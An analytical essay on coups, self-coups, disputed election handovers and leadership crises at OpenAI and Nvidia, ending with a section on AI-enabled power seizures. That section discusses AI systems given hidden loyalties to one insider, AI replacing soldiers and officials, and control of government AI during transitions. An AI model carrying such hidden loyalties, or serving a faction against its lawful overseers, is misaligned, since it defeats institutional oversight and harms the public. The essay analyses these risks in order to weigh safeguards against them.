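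That pattern does not show how often unpopular lame ducks fall. To measure that, we would need to count all of them, including those who handed over power quietly. Boris Yeltsin of Russia, for example, was deeply unpopular and near the end of his last term in 1999, and powerful governors formed a party to compete for the succession. But his chosen successor, Vladimir Putin, quickly became popular, and most of the governors came to support him.

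The colour revolutions were driven by crowds, so they were not coups. Desertion by insiders still mattered, because police and officials who are looking for their next patron may refuse to clear protesters from the streets for the president.

### Breaking a term limit

Presidents can avoid becoming lame ducks by postponing the date they must leave office. Putin did this in 2020, when constitutional changes allowed him to stay until 2036 instead of leaving in 2024. In Zhu's count, most unconstitutional attempts to prolong a term succeeded, so leaders have reason to think theirs would too.

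Breaking a term limit can give officers a reason to stage a coup, and the public may support them. Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, dissolved parliament and the constitutional court in 2009 to stay in office beyond December, when his last term was due to end. Soldiers overthrew him the following February. In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré tried to change the constitution so that he could run again, and in October 2014 protesters set fire to parliament on the day it was due to vote on the change. He resigned the next day and the army took over. Alpha Condé of Guinea won a disputed third term in October 2020, and his own special forces removed him in September 2021.

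Other leaders have evaded term limits without being overthrown. Uganda abolished its presidential term limit in 2005, and Yoweri Museveni was still president in 2026. The three West African cases therefore cannot show that evasion raises the risk of a coup, especially since all three countries had already experienced several coups.

Leaving on time could have exposed each of these presidents to other dangers, such as desertion by allies or prosecution by a successor. A fair comparison would follow leaders who tried to evade a term limit and leaders who obeyed one through the last years of the old term and the first years of the new one. It would also have to account for selection, since leaders who expect resistance may not try to evade the limit.

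### When do leaders refuse to go?

Whether a leader who has lost an election attempts a self-coup depends on what will happen to him if he leaves and whether he has armed support to stay. Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to him and a failed self-coup is worth −60. If he can retire safely, which is worth 30, an attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 56%. If he expects to go to prison, which is worth −40, any chance above 12.5% is enough.

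The prospect of prosecution after leaving office can therefore make leaders more willing to break the law before they go, though prosecuting former leaders may also deter their successors. Goemans found that most leaders who leave office in the regular way are safe afterwards, so the temptation to break the law is greatest for those with reason to think they would not be.

Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, published in the journal *Government and Opposition*, compared 31 self-coups between 1951 and 2021 in which a chief executive interfered with another branch of government. For all but the monarchies, they report these results:

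| Type of government | Self-coups | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Presidential democracy | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Parliamentary democracy | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The article gives dictatorships' share of the self-coups as 63%, but 21 out of 31 is 68%. Its table implies four successes in democracies, but the discussion names only three countries where a self-coup succeeded (Pakistan, Peru and Uruguay). These inconsistencies are too small to explain the contrast between dictatorships and presidential democracies.

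The sample may be a bigger problem. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight datasets with original research and verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, nearly five times as many. Goldsmith also found large discrepancies between the existing lists. A rate based on seven presidential democracies could easily change with the longer list.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that military support decides whether a self-coup succeeds. In Peru, for example, tanks surrounded Congress and kept its members out. All but one of the self-coups that failed in democracies lacked military support. The exception was in El Salvador in February 2020, when President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police officers to demand approval of a loan, then backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against him.

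The pattern is convincing, but military support may partly result from how the attempt is going, since generals, like other insiders, may join the side they expect to win. When Ecuador's president, Lucio Gutiérrez, tried to remove the Supreme Court in 2005, the armed forces abandoned him only after Congress voted to depose him.

Most of these leaders were in conflict with a legislature or a court in the middle of a term. Only two of the democratic cases, the United States in 2020–21 and The Gambia in 2016–17, followed an election defeat. Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia lost on 1 December 2016, conceded, then rejected the result and declared a state of emergency. His army would not fight for him, and troops from neighbouring countries forced him out in January 2017. Both attempts failed, but two cases are too few to tell us much about the odds of success.

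### Four disputed transfers

In the recent cases below, the people who tried to change the outcome had very different amounts of time and force.

| | Gabon, 2023 | Guinea-Bissau, 2025 | Brazil, 2022–23 | United States, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 26 August | 23 November | 30 October (runoff) | 3 November |
| Result | 30 August, 4 days later | Never announced | Same day | Media projections on 7 November; count in Congress on 6–7 January |
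| Scheduled handover | None, as the incumbent was declared the winner | Never reached | 1 January, 63 days after the vote | 20 January, 78 days after the vote |
| Main events | Coup within an hour of the result | Coup 3 days after the vote | Plans in December; riot on 8 January | Attack on the Capitol on 6 January |
| Control of force | Presidential guard | Army | Outgoing president until 1 January, then his successor | Outgoing president until 20 January |

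In Gabon, the electoral authorities announced before dawn that Ali Bongo had won a third term with about 64% of the vote. Officers then appeared on television, annulled the election and dissolved the country's institutions. Their leader, General Brice Oligui Nguema, commanded the guard assigned to protect Bongo. He therefore had far more force behind him than the lieutenant who led the failed attempt of 2019.

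The opposition had already rejected the vote as fraudulent, so the officers could expect few people to defend Bongo in the streets. They also kept his main challenger, Albert Ondo Ossa, who said he had won, from taking office. The coup fits Wig and Rød's account of insiders sacrificing an unpopular leader, though the guard may have been planning to act for other reasons. Oligui Nguema won the presidential election in April 2025.

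The soldiers in Guinea-Bissau staged their coup before officials had announced a winner. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and the opposition candidate, Fernando Dias, had both claimed victory, according to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026). Because the officers stopped the announcement, they did not have to overthrow a certified winner. Some West African politicians suspected that Embaló had arranged the coup to avoid defeat. If so, it was closer to a self-coup, even though he will appear in the data as its victim.

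The new leader, General Horta Inta-a, promised elections within a year. Instead, the government repressed political parties, according to allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026). On 26 November 2026, the first anniversary of the coup, Horta Inta-a postponed the elections to 26 November 2028, saying the technical, material and financial conditions were not in place.

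Brazil's electronic voting system produced a result within hours of the presidential runoff in October 2022, showing that Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had beaten President Jair Bolsonaro by less than two percentage points. Bolsonaro remained commander-in-chief for another nine weeks. In December he spoke to the heads of the armed forces about measures to overturn the result. The army and air force commanders later testified that they had refused to take part. In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and several allies, including the former navy commander, of attempting a coup.

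Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Brazil's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace on 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, and many called for the army to step in. By then Lula commanded the armed forces and could put the capital's police under federal control. The riot might have been much more dangerous ten days earlier, when Bolsonaro was still president.

In the United States, Donald Trump was still president when his supporters attacked the Capitol. Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe how he had first pressed the Justice Department, state officials and the vice-president to help overturn Joe Biden's victory. On 19 December he invited supporters to Washington for 6 January, when Congress would count the electoral votes. The count is normally a formality, but the law fixes its date and place, so it gave people across the country a common target, much as an election does.

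Whether the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol was a coup attempt depends on the definition, which Powell and other political scientists debated in *A coup at the Capitol?* (2022). The attack falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition because nobody was trying to remove the sitting president. Pion-Berlin and colleagues call it a self-coup attempt because they conclude that Trump instigated it to stay in power. Trump denies this, and prosecutors dropped the federal case against him after he won the 2024 election.

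Pion-Berlin and colleagues attribute the failure of Trump's attempt to stay in office to a lack of military support. General Mark Milley, the country's top officer, had signalled for months that the armed forces would stay out of the dispute. After delays that they blame on Trump, the National Guard helped to clear the Capitol, and on 12 January the service chiefs told their troops that Biden would be inaugurated. But Trump never directly ordered the armed forces to help him stay. Judges, state officials and the vice-president had all refused to change the result before any general had to choose whether to help him, so their refusals may have mattered as much.

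Shortening the period between an election and the handover would give a defeated leader less time in command of the armed forces, but it would also leave less time for recounts and court cases, which can persuade the losing side that the result is genuine. In Gabon and Guinea-Bissau, officers could stage coups within days of the vote because they already controlled the troops in the capital.

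## What have leadership crises at AI companies shown?

A board that dismisses a chief executive under its charter acts lawfully, so the dismissal is not a coup, even if journalists call it one. The nearest political equivalent is a leader's removal within the rules. Such disputes are still useful evidence about insiders, because a board with the legal right to choose a leader may find that nobody will follow its choice. This happened at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in November 2023. Three years later Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost its chief executive and took him back within two weeks.

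### How OpenAI's board prepared

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, including its commercial arm. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. The board had nine directors at the start of the year, and three of them left by the summer. The remaining six were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The departures gave Sutskever and the outsiders a majority, since they now held four of the six votes instead of four of nine.

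Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had been waiting to act until a majority of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Altman had been chief executive for more than four years when Sutskever acted, so a change in the number of votes needed seems to have mattered more than Altman's tenure.

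The lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in April 2026 and produced much of the sworn evidence about the crisis. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026), Toner testified that Sutskever's decision to confide in her was a starting point for the dismissal, but that no single event had caused it. The article also says the directors were worried about a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of consistently lying and setting executives against one another.

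Some of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In recorded testimony, she said that Altman told different people opposite things and accused him of "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman disputes this description. In his testimony, he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" for which the board gave little justification, according to Quartz (2026).

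Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. Coup plotters face a similar problem, since each person they tell in advance might support them afterwards but might also warn the leader. The directors kept their plans secret, which left Altman no time to respond but also left them no time to find out whether Microsoft, the executives and the staff would accept his removal.

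### Five days without an accepted leader

OpenAI had three chief executives in three days.

| Date in November 2023 | Chief executive | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 | Altman, then Murati | The board dismisses Altman by video call and removes Brockman as chair; Brockman resigns from the company |
| Saturday 18 | Murati | Investors and executives press for Altman's return; directors discuss a merger with a rival developer, Anthropic |
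| Sunday 19 | Murati, then Emmett Shear | Talks on Altman's return fail; the board appoints Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch |
| Monday 20 | Shear | Microsoft says it is hiring Altman and Brockman; more than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to follow them |
| Tuesday 21 | Shear | Late in the evening, OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI only shortly before the public did. Nadella testified in 2026 that he never got a clear explanation of the lack of candour the board alleged, and he described the board's conduct as "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

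Murati, the board's first choice of interim leader, did not keep the company united. She had criticised Altman to Sutskever, but after the board dismissed Altman, she worked to bring him back. Fortune (2026) reports an exchange from the trial exhibits in which Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". The board replaced her with Shear, an outsider with no following among the staff.

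On Monday even Sutskever signed the staff letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and resign. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. He was the board's fourth vote, so once he changed sides, the other three no longer had a majority of the original six directors.

Altman and Brockman had left the board by then, so the three outside directors could still outvote Sutskever. They could have kept Shear in charge, but the company would have had very few employees.

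Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days after his dismissal, whereas Bloomberg Government reports five. The difference is probably because OpenAI announced his return late on Tuesday evening in California, when it was already Wednesday on the east coast.

### Why the staff's threat worked

Employees usually cannot overrule a company's board by threatening to leave, because most of them would be worse off if they left. Suppose an OpenAI employee's job and shares were worth 40 to her under the new leadership and her best alternative was worth 30. She would prefer to stay, so the board could ignore her threat.

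Microsoft changed this calculation by telling the staff that it had jobs for all of them. If the offer raised the value of her best alternative from 30 to 60, she would prefer leaving to staying, which she valued at 40. The offer also gave her reason to expect others to leave. OpenAI would be worth much less without most of its researchers, so the value of staying might fall to 10. She would then prefer to leave even if her best alternative were still worth only 30. The letter showed employees how many of their colleagues were ready to leave, much as a large protest can show how little support a ruler has.

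Employees had also been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Their signatures are therefore not a reliable measure of personal loyalty to Altman, since some may have signed to protect their savings or to avoid being among the few who did not.

Nobody can know whether Microsoft would have hired 700 people, but the threat was plausible. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, a much smaller AI company.

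The outcome also depended on how the board handled the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for a committee of the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old directors dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The summary says they had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. It also criticises them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important people outside the board.

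The review is useful but not fully independent. The new directors who commissioned it had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. Its findings about the board's authority are more credible because they did not favour Altman.

A legal majority was not enough for this board to succeed. A board that had first secured Microsoft's support, lined up a willing successor and prepared a detailed explanation might have succeeded, so the case does not show that boards cannot remove popular leaders of AI companies.

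### Who gained power afterwards?

Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. McCauley, a director since November 2018, resigned after the reinstatement, according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, when the review ended. Sutskever left the company that May, and Murati left in September.

This resembles the aftermath of failed coups, when leaders often gain personal power and their opponents lose their positions. But Altman had to accept a board he did not chair and an investigation into his conduct, which few rulers do after surviving a coup attempt. Sutskever and Murati also had good alternatives and soon founded their own AI companies, so their departures are weak evidence of a purge.

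### Did anyone take control of the models or computers?

The crisis at OpenAI was a fight over who would run the company and who would work for it. The main public accounts describe no attempt to copy its models, lock colleagues out of its systems or redirect its computing power, and ChatGPT stayed online.

Microsoft's position was unusual because it supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and held rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. Nadella said publicly during the crisis that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared. The directors could see how dependent they were without Nadella having to cut off any computing. Sutskever testified at the trial that without funding there would be no big computer.

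Control over technology can therefore affect the outcome even if nobody uses it. But the 2023 OpenAI crisis is weak evidence about what insiders would do with much more powerful AI, because OpenAI's models could not yet replace the researchers who were threatening to leave. If a board could run the company with AI systems and a handful of loyal staff, a letter from 700 employees would put much less pressure on it.

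### Nvidia's eleven days

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within five days, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not make the dismissal last without the support of employees and investors.

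Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*, describe what followed. The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and the board appointed its first chairman, the investor Harvey Jones. On 13 November supporters began a petition for Huang's return, and many current and former employees and investors signed it. President Donald Trump said on 16 November that he would not mind if Nvidia reinstated Huang. Around 17 November the board nevertheless rejected Huang's offer to return.

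Six days later, the board reinstated Huang. Trump had written the day before that reinstatement would be best for the company and the country (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nvidia said that its directors had voted unanimously after talking to Huang and hearing from senior US officials. In ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026), Trump takes credit for convincing the directors.

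The order of events supports part of that claim. The petition had not persuaded the board by 17 November, and Huang returned only after the White House intervened. But there are at least two explanations for the intervention's success. The directors may have feared angering a government that decides which chips Nvidia can export. Or they may have wanted Huang back all along and needed an assurance that this was safe. Orton reports that, according to Trump, the attorney general had given an assurance that officials knew of nothing illegal Huang had done and did not see his return as a security risk. The reasons listed in International Business Times' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Brief Exit* (2026) (candour, market support and the lack of a security risk) fit the second explanation slightly better.

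Nvidia's share price rose by roughly 30% when the market opened on the day Jensen Huang returned (Combs, 2026, *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia*). Investors wanted him back, though some of the rise may reflect relief that the dispute with Washington was ending rather than confidence in Huang.

Outsiders with no legal right to appoint the chief executive had a large influence at both companies. Microsoft gave OpenAI's employees somewhere else to work, while the White House dealt with Nvidia's directors. At Nvidia, too, the dispute was about leadership rather than access to technology. Its large customers order chips months ahead, so an 11-day change of leader could hardly have altered who received them.

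### Are new chief executives in more danger?

Altman and Huang do not fit the pattern in which leaders are most vulnerable soon after taking office. Altman was in his fifth year and Huang in his thirty-fourth when their boards parted with them. Their long tenures may help to explain why so many people wanted them back.

It would be misleading to treat the interim chiefs as evidence that new leaders are fragile, because the board appointed all three as short-term caretakers. Murati and Shear each lasted about two days and Kress lasted 11, so they seem to fit the pattern much better than the other two departures do. A dataset that counted everyone who held the job would contain five departures, three of them within two weeks of taking office. Lists of political leaders have the same problem with acting presidents.

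Broader research on companies gives the early-danger pattern some support. Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, estimate that between 38% and 55% of departing chief executives would have stayed if their companies had done well, and that the share is higher early in a chief executive's tenure. But the share could be higher early on simply because few people retire in their second year, even if the risk of losing the job over poor performance is no greater then.

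They also find that boards seem to learn slowly about a chief executive's ability and act as if it changes often. If ability were fixed and boards learned quickly, boards would dismiss weak leaders early and the rest would be fairly safe. If ability changes, or the company comes to need different skills, a leader can be at risk of dismissal in any year.

Neither result can be applied directly to Altman or Huang. Both boards acted over conduct or trust while their companies were doing very well.

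### Who can remove the leaders now?

The board of an American company normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so what matters most is who chooses the directors. This differs greatly among the large AI companies.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Chief executive's voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven; the founders can choose three | One of seven founders who share 50.1% of general votes |
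| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | No controlling vote |
| Meta | Shareholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of votes | A majority |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority of votes | Very small |
| Nvidia | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Under 4% |

Zuckerberg is the hardest of these leaders to remove, because he can replace directors who try to dismiss him. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, could not keep his job for long if the company's two founders wanted somebody else. Huang could not replace his directors, and his board could refuse to take him back for as long as it was willing to bear the pressure.

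OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, but a non-profit can still appoint and remove the company's directors. Altman is formally as easy to dismiss as he was in 2023, though dismissing him is probably harder in practice, because the directors know that he returned within days last time and that most of those who fired him lost their board seats.

### Anthropic's divided control

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure that divides power between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is meant to make the company balance its investors' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, also published by Anthropic, describes arrangements meant to keep the five trustees from having any financial interest in the company.

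Anthropic's trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Together, those four have enough votes to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they can act only through the directors they choose.

Seven co-founders, including Amodei, jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. This is enough to elect the other three directors, so Amodei could lose his job as chief executive and still sit on the board. The founders' ordinary shares, about 240 million each, are roughly a tenth of the company.

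The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. If they don't, the special share follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Ordinary shareholders, who normally have no say, would then decide the outcome. For example, if they split 70 to 30 in favour of a new director, the founders' 50.1% would split the same way and the new director would win.

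Small details of a board's makeup and voting rules could decide a dispute. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026, before the share sale, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. The trust's directors were then three out of six, so they could not outvote the others even if they all agreed. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats also requires additional approval. The trust may therefore be unable to secure its majority on its own.

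Non-founder employees hold another class of shares, which carries votes only on certain matters. Business Standard (2026), in *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, had earlier described these as tie-breaking votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay.

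If that is right, employees have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised through a letter. This might make a crisis calmer, because trustees would know in advance that they needed the employees' support. But directors can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, while a shareholder vote takes time, so for days or weeks the company could have a new leader whom the founders and staff were trying to remove.

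### What happens when the founders leave?

At Anthropic, the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the group that holds it for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors, while the trust would continue to elect four. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Power would therefore move gradually from the founders towards the small group of trustees.

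This rule settles who will choose the directors, but a founder's sudden death or illness could still set off a contest over who runs the company. Investors have some reason to worry about this. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists even Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. It also covers a possible nationalisation, Nolan reports, which would replace all of these arrangements at once.

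Controlling votes can also pass to heirs. Facebook (now Meta) told investors in its 2012 prospectus that when Zuckerberg died, his shares would go to whomever he had designated. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his own children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman was Musk's opponent in court, so his account should be treated with some caution.

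Someone due to inherit voting rights in a company threatens its chief executive less than a crown prince threatens a king, because the heir may have no job or allies there. For the same reason, the heir may struggle to control the company. OpenAI's directors had enough votes to replace the chief executive in November 2023, but the successor they chose lasted two days.

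## Could AI insiders seize power during a change of leadership?

The threat by OpenAI's staff to leave in 2023 would have mattered little if AI systems could have done their work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue more broadly that AI could replace many of the people a coup now needs, so that a very small group could seize power.

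### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey orders, officials who carry out policies and workers who keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, as Brazil's army and air force commanders say they did when Jair Bolsonaro wanted to overturn his election defeat. Davidson and colleagues argue that this check disappears if AI systems can do the same work and a few people control those systems.

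"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. An insider could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve an organisation but favour one person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, persuasion and weapons development.

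Hidden loyalties in AI systems matter especially when leaders change, because they could survive a dismissal. A general who loses his post normally loses his command too, but the AI systems a company uses could remain loyal to its former chief executive.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies use internally, argues that these companies may acquire abilities traditionally held by states, without the democratic checks that states face. It adds that a company could unintentionally gain power over a government that came to depend on its AI for critical work. A change of chief executive would then matter to the government almost as much as a change of defence minister.

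Many of these seizures would not count as coups under Powell and Thyne's definition. A president who used AI to stay in office illegally would be attempting a self-coup. Company executives who took over a government would be outsiders to the state, and a struggle for control of a company is not a coup. We therefore cannot use coup statistics to estimate how likely such events are, though the reasons coups happen may still apply.

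### Does the comparison with coups hold?

A change of leader is dangerous partly because insiders have little loyalty to the newcomer. AI would make their loyalty matter less if the new leader controlled the systems. In Boix and Svolik's model, for example, if AI raised a ruler's share of power from 20% to 40%, a challenger would need all of his allies instead of half. But a new leader who depends on his predecessor's aides to operate the systems could be weaker than one with an ordinary staff.

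AI would probably increase insiders' fear of dismissal, at least for a while. The minister in the earlier example valued his post at 15 and a coup attempt at 12, so he stayed loyal. If there is a 40% chance that AI will replace him, the post is worth only 9 to him, and the coup attempt becomes the better option. He also has to act before he is replaced, while he still has staff or troops. Automation is like a purge that everyone expects, so the danger may peak between its announcement and its completion, then fall.

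AI's effect on disputes over who is in charge depends on how organisations design their systems. When Nawaz Sharif dismissed Pakistan's army chief in 1999, officers chose which of two commanders to obey. If AI systems instead obeyed whoever held the right credentials, one side could win a dispute in minutes by controlling the accounts. Similarly, human supporters may desert a dying ruler, but AI systems could go on carrying out orders that his aides gave in his name. AI would therefore make unclear authority more dangerous unless the organisation had decided in advance whose instructions the systems should follow.

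Plotters could coordinate more easily, because fewer people would need to keep the secret. If each member of a plot has a 95% chance of not giving it away, a plot of 20 people stays secret 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$) and a plot of three stays secret 86% of the time. AI could also help a leader watch his subordinates. If it cut each plotter's chance of keeping the secret to 80%, a plot of three would stay secret only 51% of the time, but that is still more often than a plot of 20 under today's conditions. A single plotter with enough capable AI systems would not need to coordinate with anyone.

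Force is the requirement for a coup that AI is least likely to remove. A company's models cannot arrest a president, and they run in data centres that police or soldiers can enter. But AI could change who controls the force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which examines the problems that very rapid AI progress could bring, warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely. Control would pass from thousands of soldiers, who can refuse an order, to the few people who direct the software. Inside a company, the equivalent of force is access to the models and computers, which a few people may already control.

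### When would the danger be greatest?

If AI lets a leader rely on fewer allies, colleagues will find it harder to overthrow him early in his tenure. The same change makes it easier for him to seize more power. How soon he could seize it depends on whether the AI systems obey whoever holds the office or he must first bring them under his personal control.

Suppose a leader needs control of 60% of an organisation's essential work to seize power illegally. Each year he can put loyal people in charge of 10% of the work that people do. If AI does half of the work and he has to take control of the AI systems gradually, he gains control of 20% of that half each year.

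| Who does the essential work | Control on the first day | Gain each year | Time to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 10 points | 6 years |
| People and AI equally; AI must come under his personal control | 0% | 15 points | 4 years |
| People and AI equally; AI obeys whoever holds the office | 50% | 5 points | 2 years |

If control of the AI comes with the office, a leader loses it when he leaves and his successor gains it at once. If AI did 60% of the work, every new leader could then seize power on the first day. If control is personal, the danger comes mostly from established leaders, who may keep some control after they leave.

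Evidence on self-coups makes the danger from established leaders more worrying. Pion-Berlin and colleagues studied self-coup attempts in democracies and found that nearly all the failed ones lacked military support. AI that could replace this support would remove the main obstacle to a self-coup.

A long-serving leader who is about to lose office may be the most dangerous kind, because he has both the control he has built up and a strong motive to use it. If so, safeguards would need to start when he learns that he has to go, because waiting until the new leader takes over would be too late.

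### Who controls government AI before a handover?

In the United States, the outgoing president commands the armed forces, including any AI they use, until noon on 20 January, when the Twentieth Amendment ends the term. The Presidential Transition Act gives the winner's team offices, money and briefings. A 2022 amendment to the Act lets both candidates receive this help if the result is still in dispute five days after the vote. The Act gives the president-elect no say over which AI systems the military uses or who controls them.

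Classified AI systems are even harder for an incoming government to check. The president has broad authority over classified information, so outgoing officials largely decide what the new team learns before the inauguration. A company that runs models on classified networks takes instructions from the administration in office.

Other laws limit what a president can order. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the army to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it, as the Insurrection Act does in some emergencies. These limits apply whether people or machines carry out the order. But they work partly because soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders and risk prosecution if they obey. Courts can't punish an AI system, so its designers would have to make it refuse such orders.

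A 2023 Defense Department directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't specify what should happen if two people claim to be president, and the department can rewrite it.

A shorter handover leaves less time for abuse. A defeated British prime minister usually leaves office the day after the election, while a defeated American president stays for 11 weeks. But a short handover also gives the new government almost no time to examine the AI systems it inherits, some of which could have hidden loyalties to people who have just left.

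Another option is to freeze who controls the government's AI systems during the transition. Under Australia's caretaker conventions, ministers are already expected to avoid major decisions around an election, though the conventions are not legally binding. A similar rule, preferably in law, could let an outgoing government keep using its AI systems but require a cross-party committee to approve any change in who controls them. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, and a leader who planned to stay in power illegally might invent an emergency to use it.

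### Reasons to doubt the argument

Nobody has yet used AI to seize a government or a leading AI company in the way Davidson and colleagues describe, but this rules out very little. Even if each of the five departures from the top job at OpenAI in 2023 and Nvidia in 2026 had carried a 45% chance of such a seizure, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none ($0.55^5$). Past cases can neither disprove nor support the argument, so any estimate of the risk is largely a judgment about future systems.

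Companies also answer to courts and governments. Police can arrest an executive, and a judge can cancel an unlawful decision, so a company would probably struggle to overthrow a powerful state on its own. These checks are less useful in disputes inside companies, because court cases often take months and OpenAI's crisis was over in five days. They also offer little protection if the head of the government is the one seizing power.

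Legal duties also depend on somebody enforcing them. When OpenAI reorganised, state attorneys general secured commitments that kept its non-profit in control of certain safety decisions, such as how quickly to resume training a model after an incident. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganisation, sees early signs that the non-profit is not exercising the oversight these commitments were meant to ensure. The campaign is not neutral, but its criticism shows that a board may not use the powers it has on paper.

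Rivals with similar models might prevent any small group from holding a decisive advantage for long, but that depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another on the same path. If capability doubles every year, the leading company's models are always about 1.2 times as capable. If it doubles every three months, they are twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, eight times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes more generally that a small lead grows when the growth rate keeps rising.

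Even an eightfold advantage might not be enough against rivals who only have to defend themselves, especially if a government can use the rivals' models. But the public may not know how large the advantage is. OpenAI has at least one model that it uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will be able to study such a model but not publish the results.

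Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on AI's capabilities. They reject the view that superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" technologies.

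The time armed forces need to adopt AI is a strong objection to the idea that it will soon replace an army in a coup. They have to buy systems, test them and change how units work, and people can object at each stage. If this takes decades, lawmakers and officers will have time to notice a president who is building a personal force.

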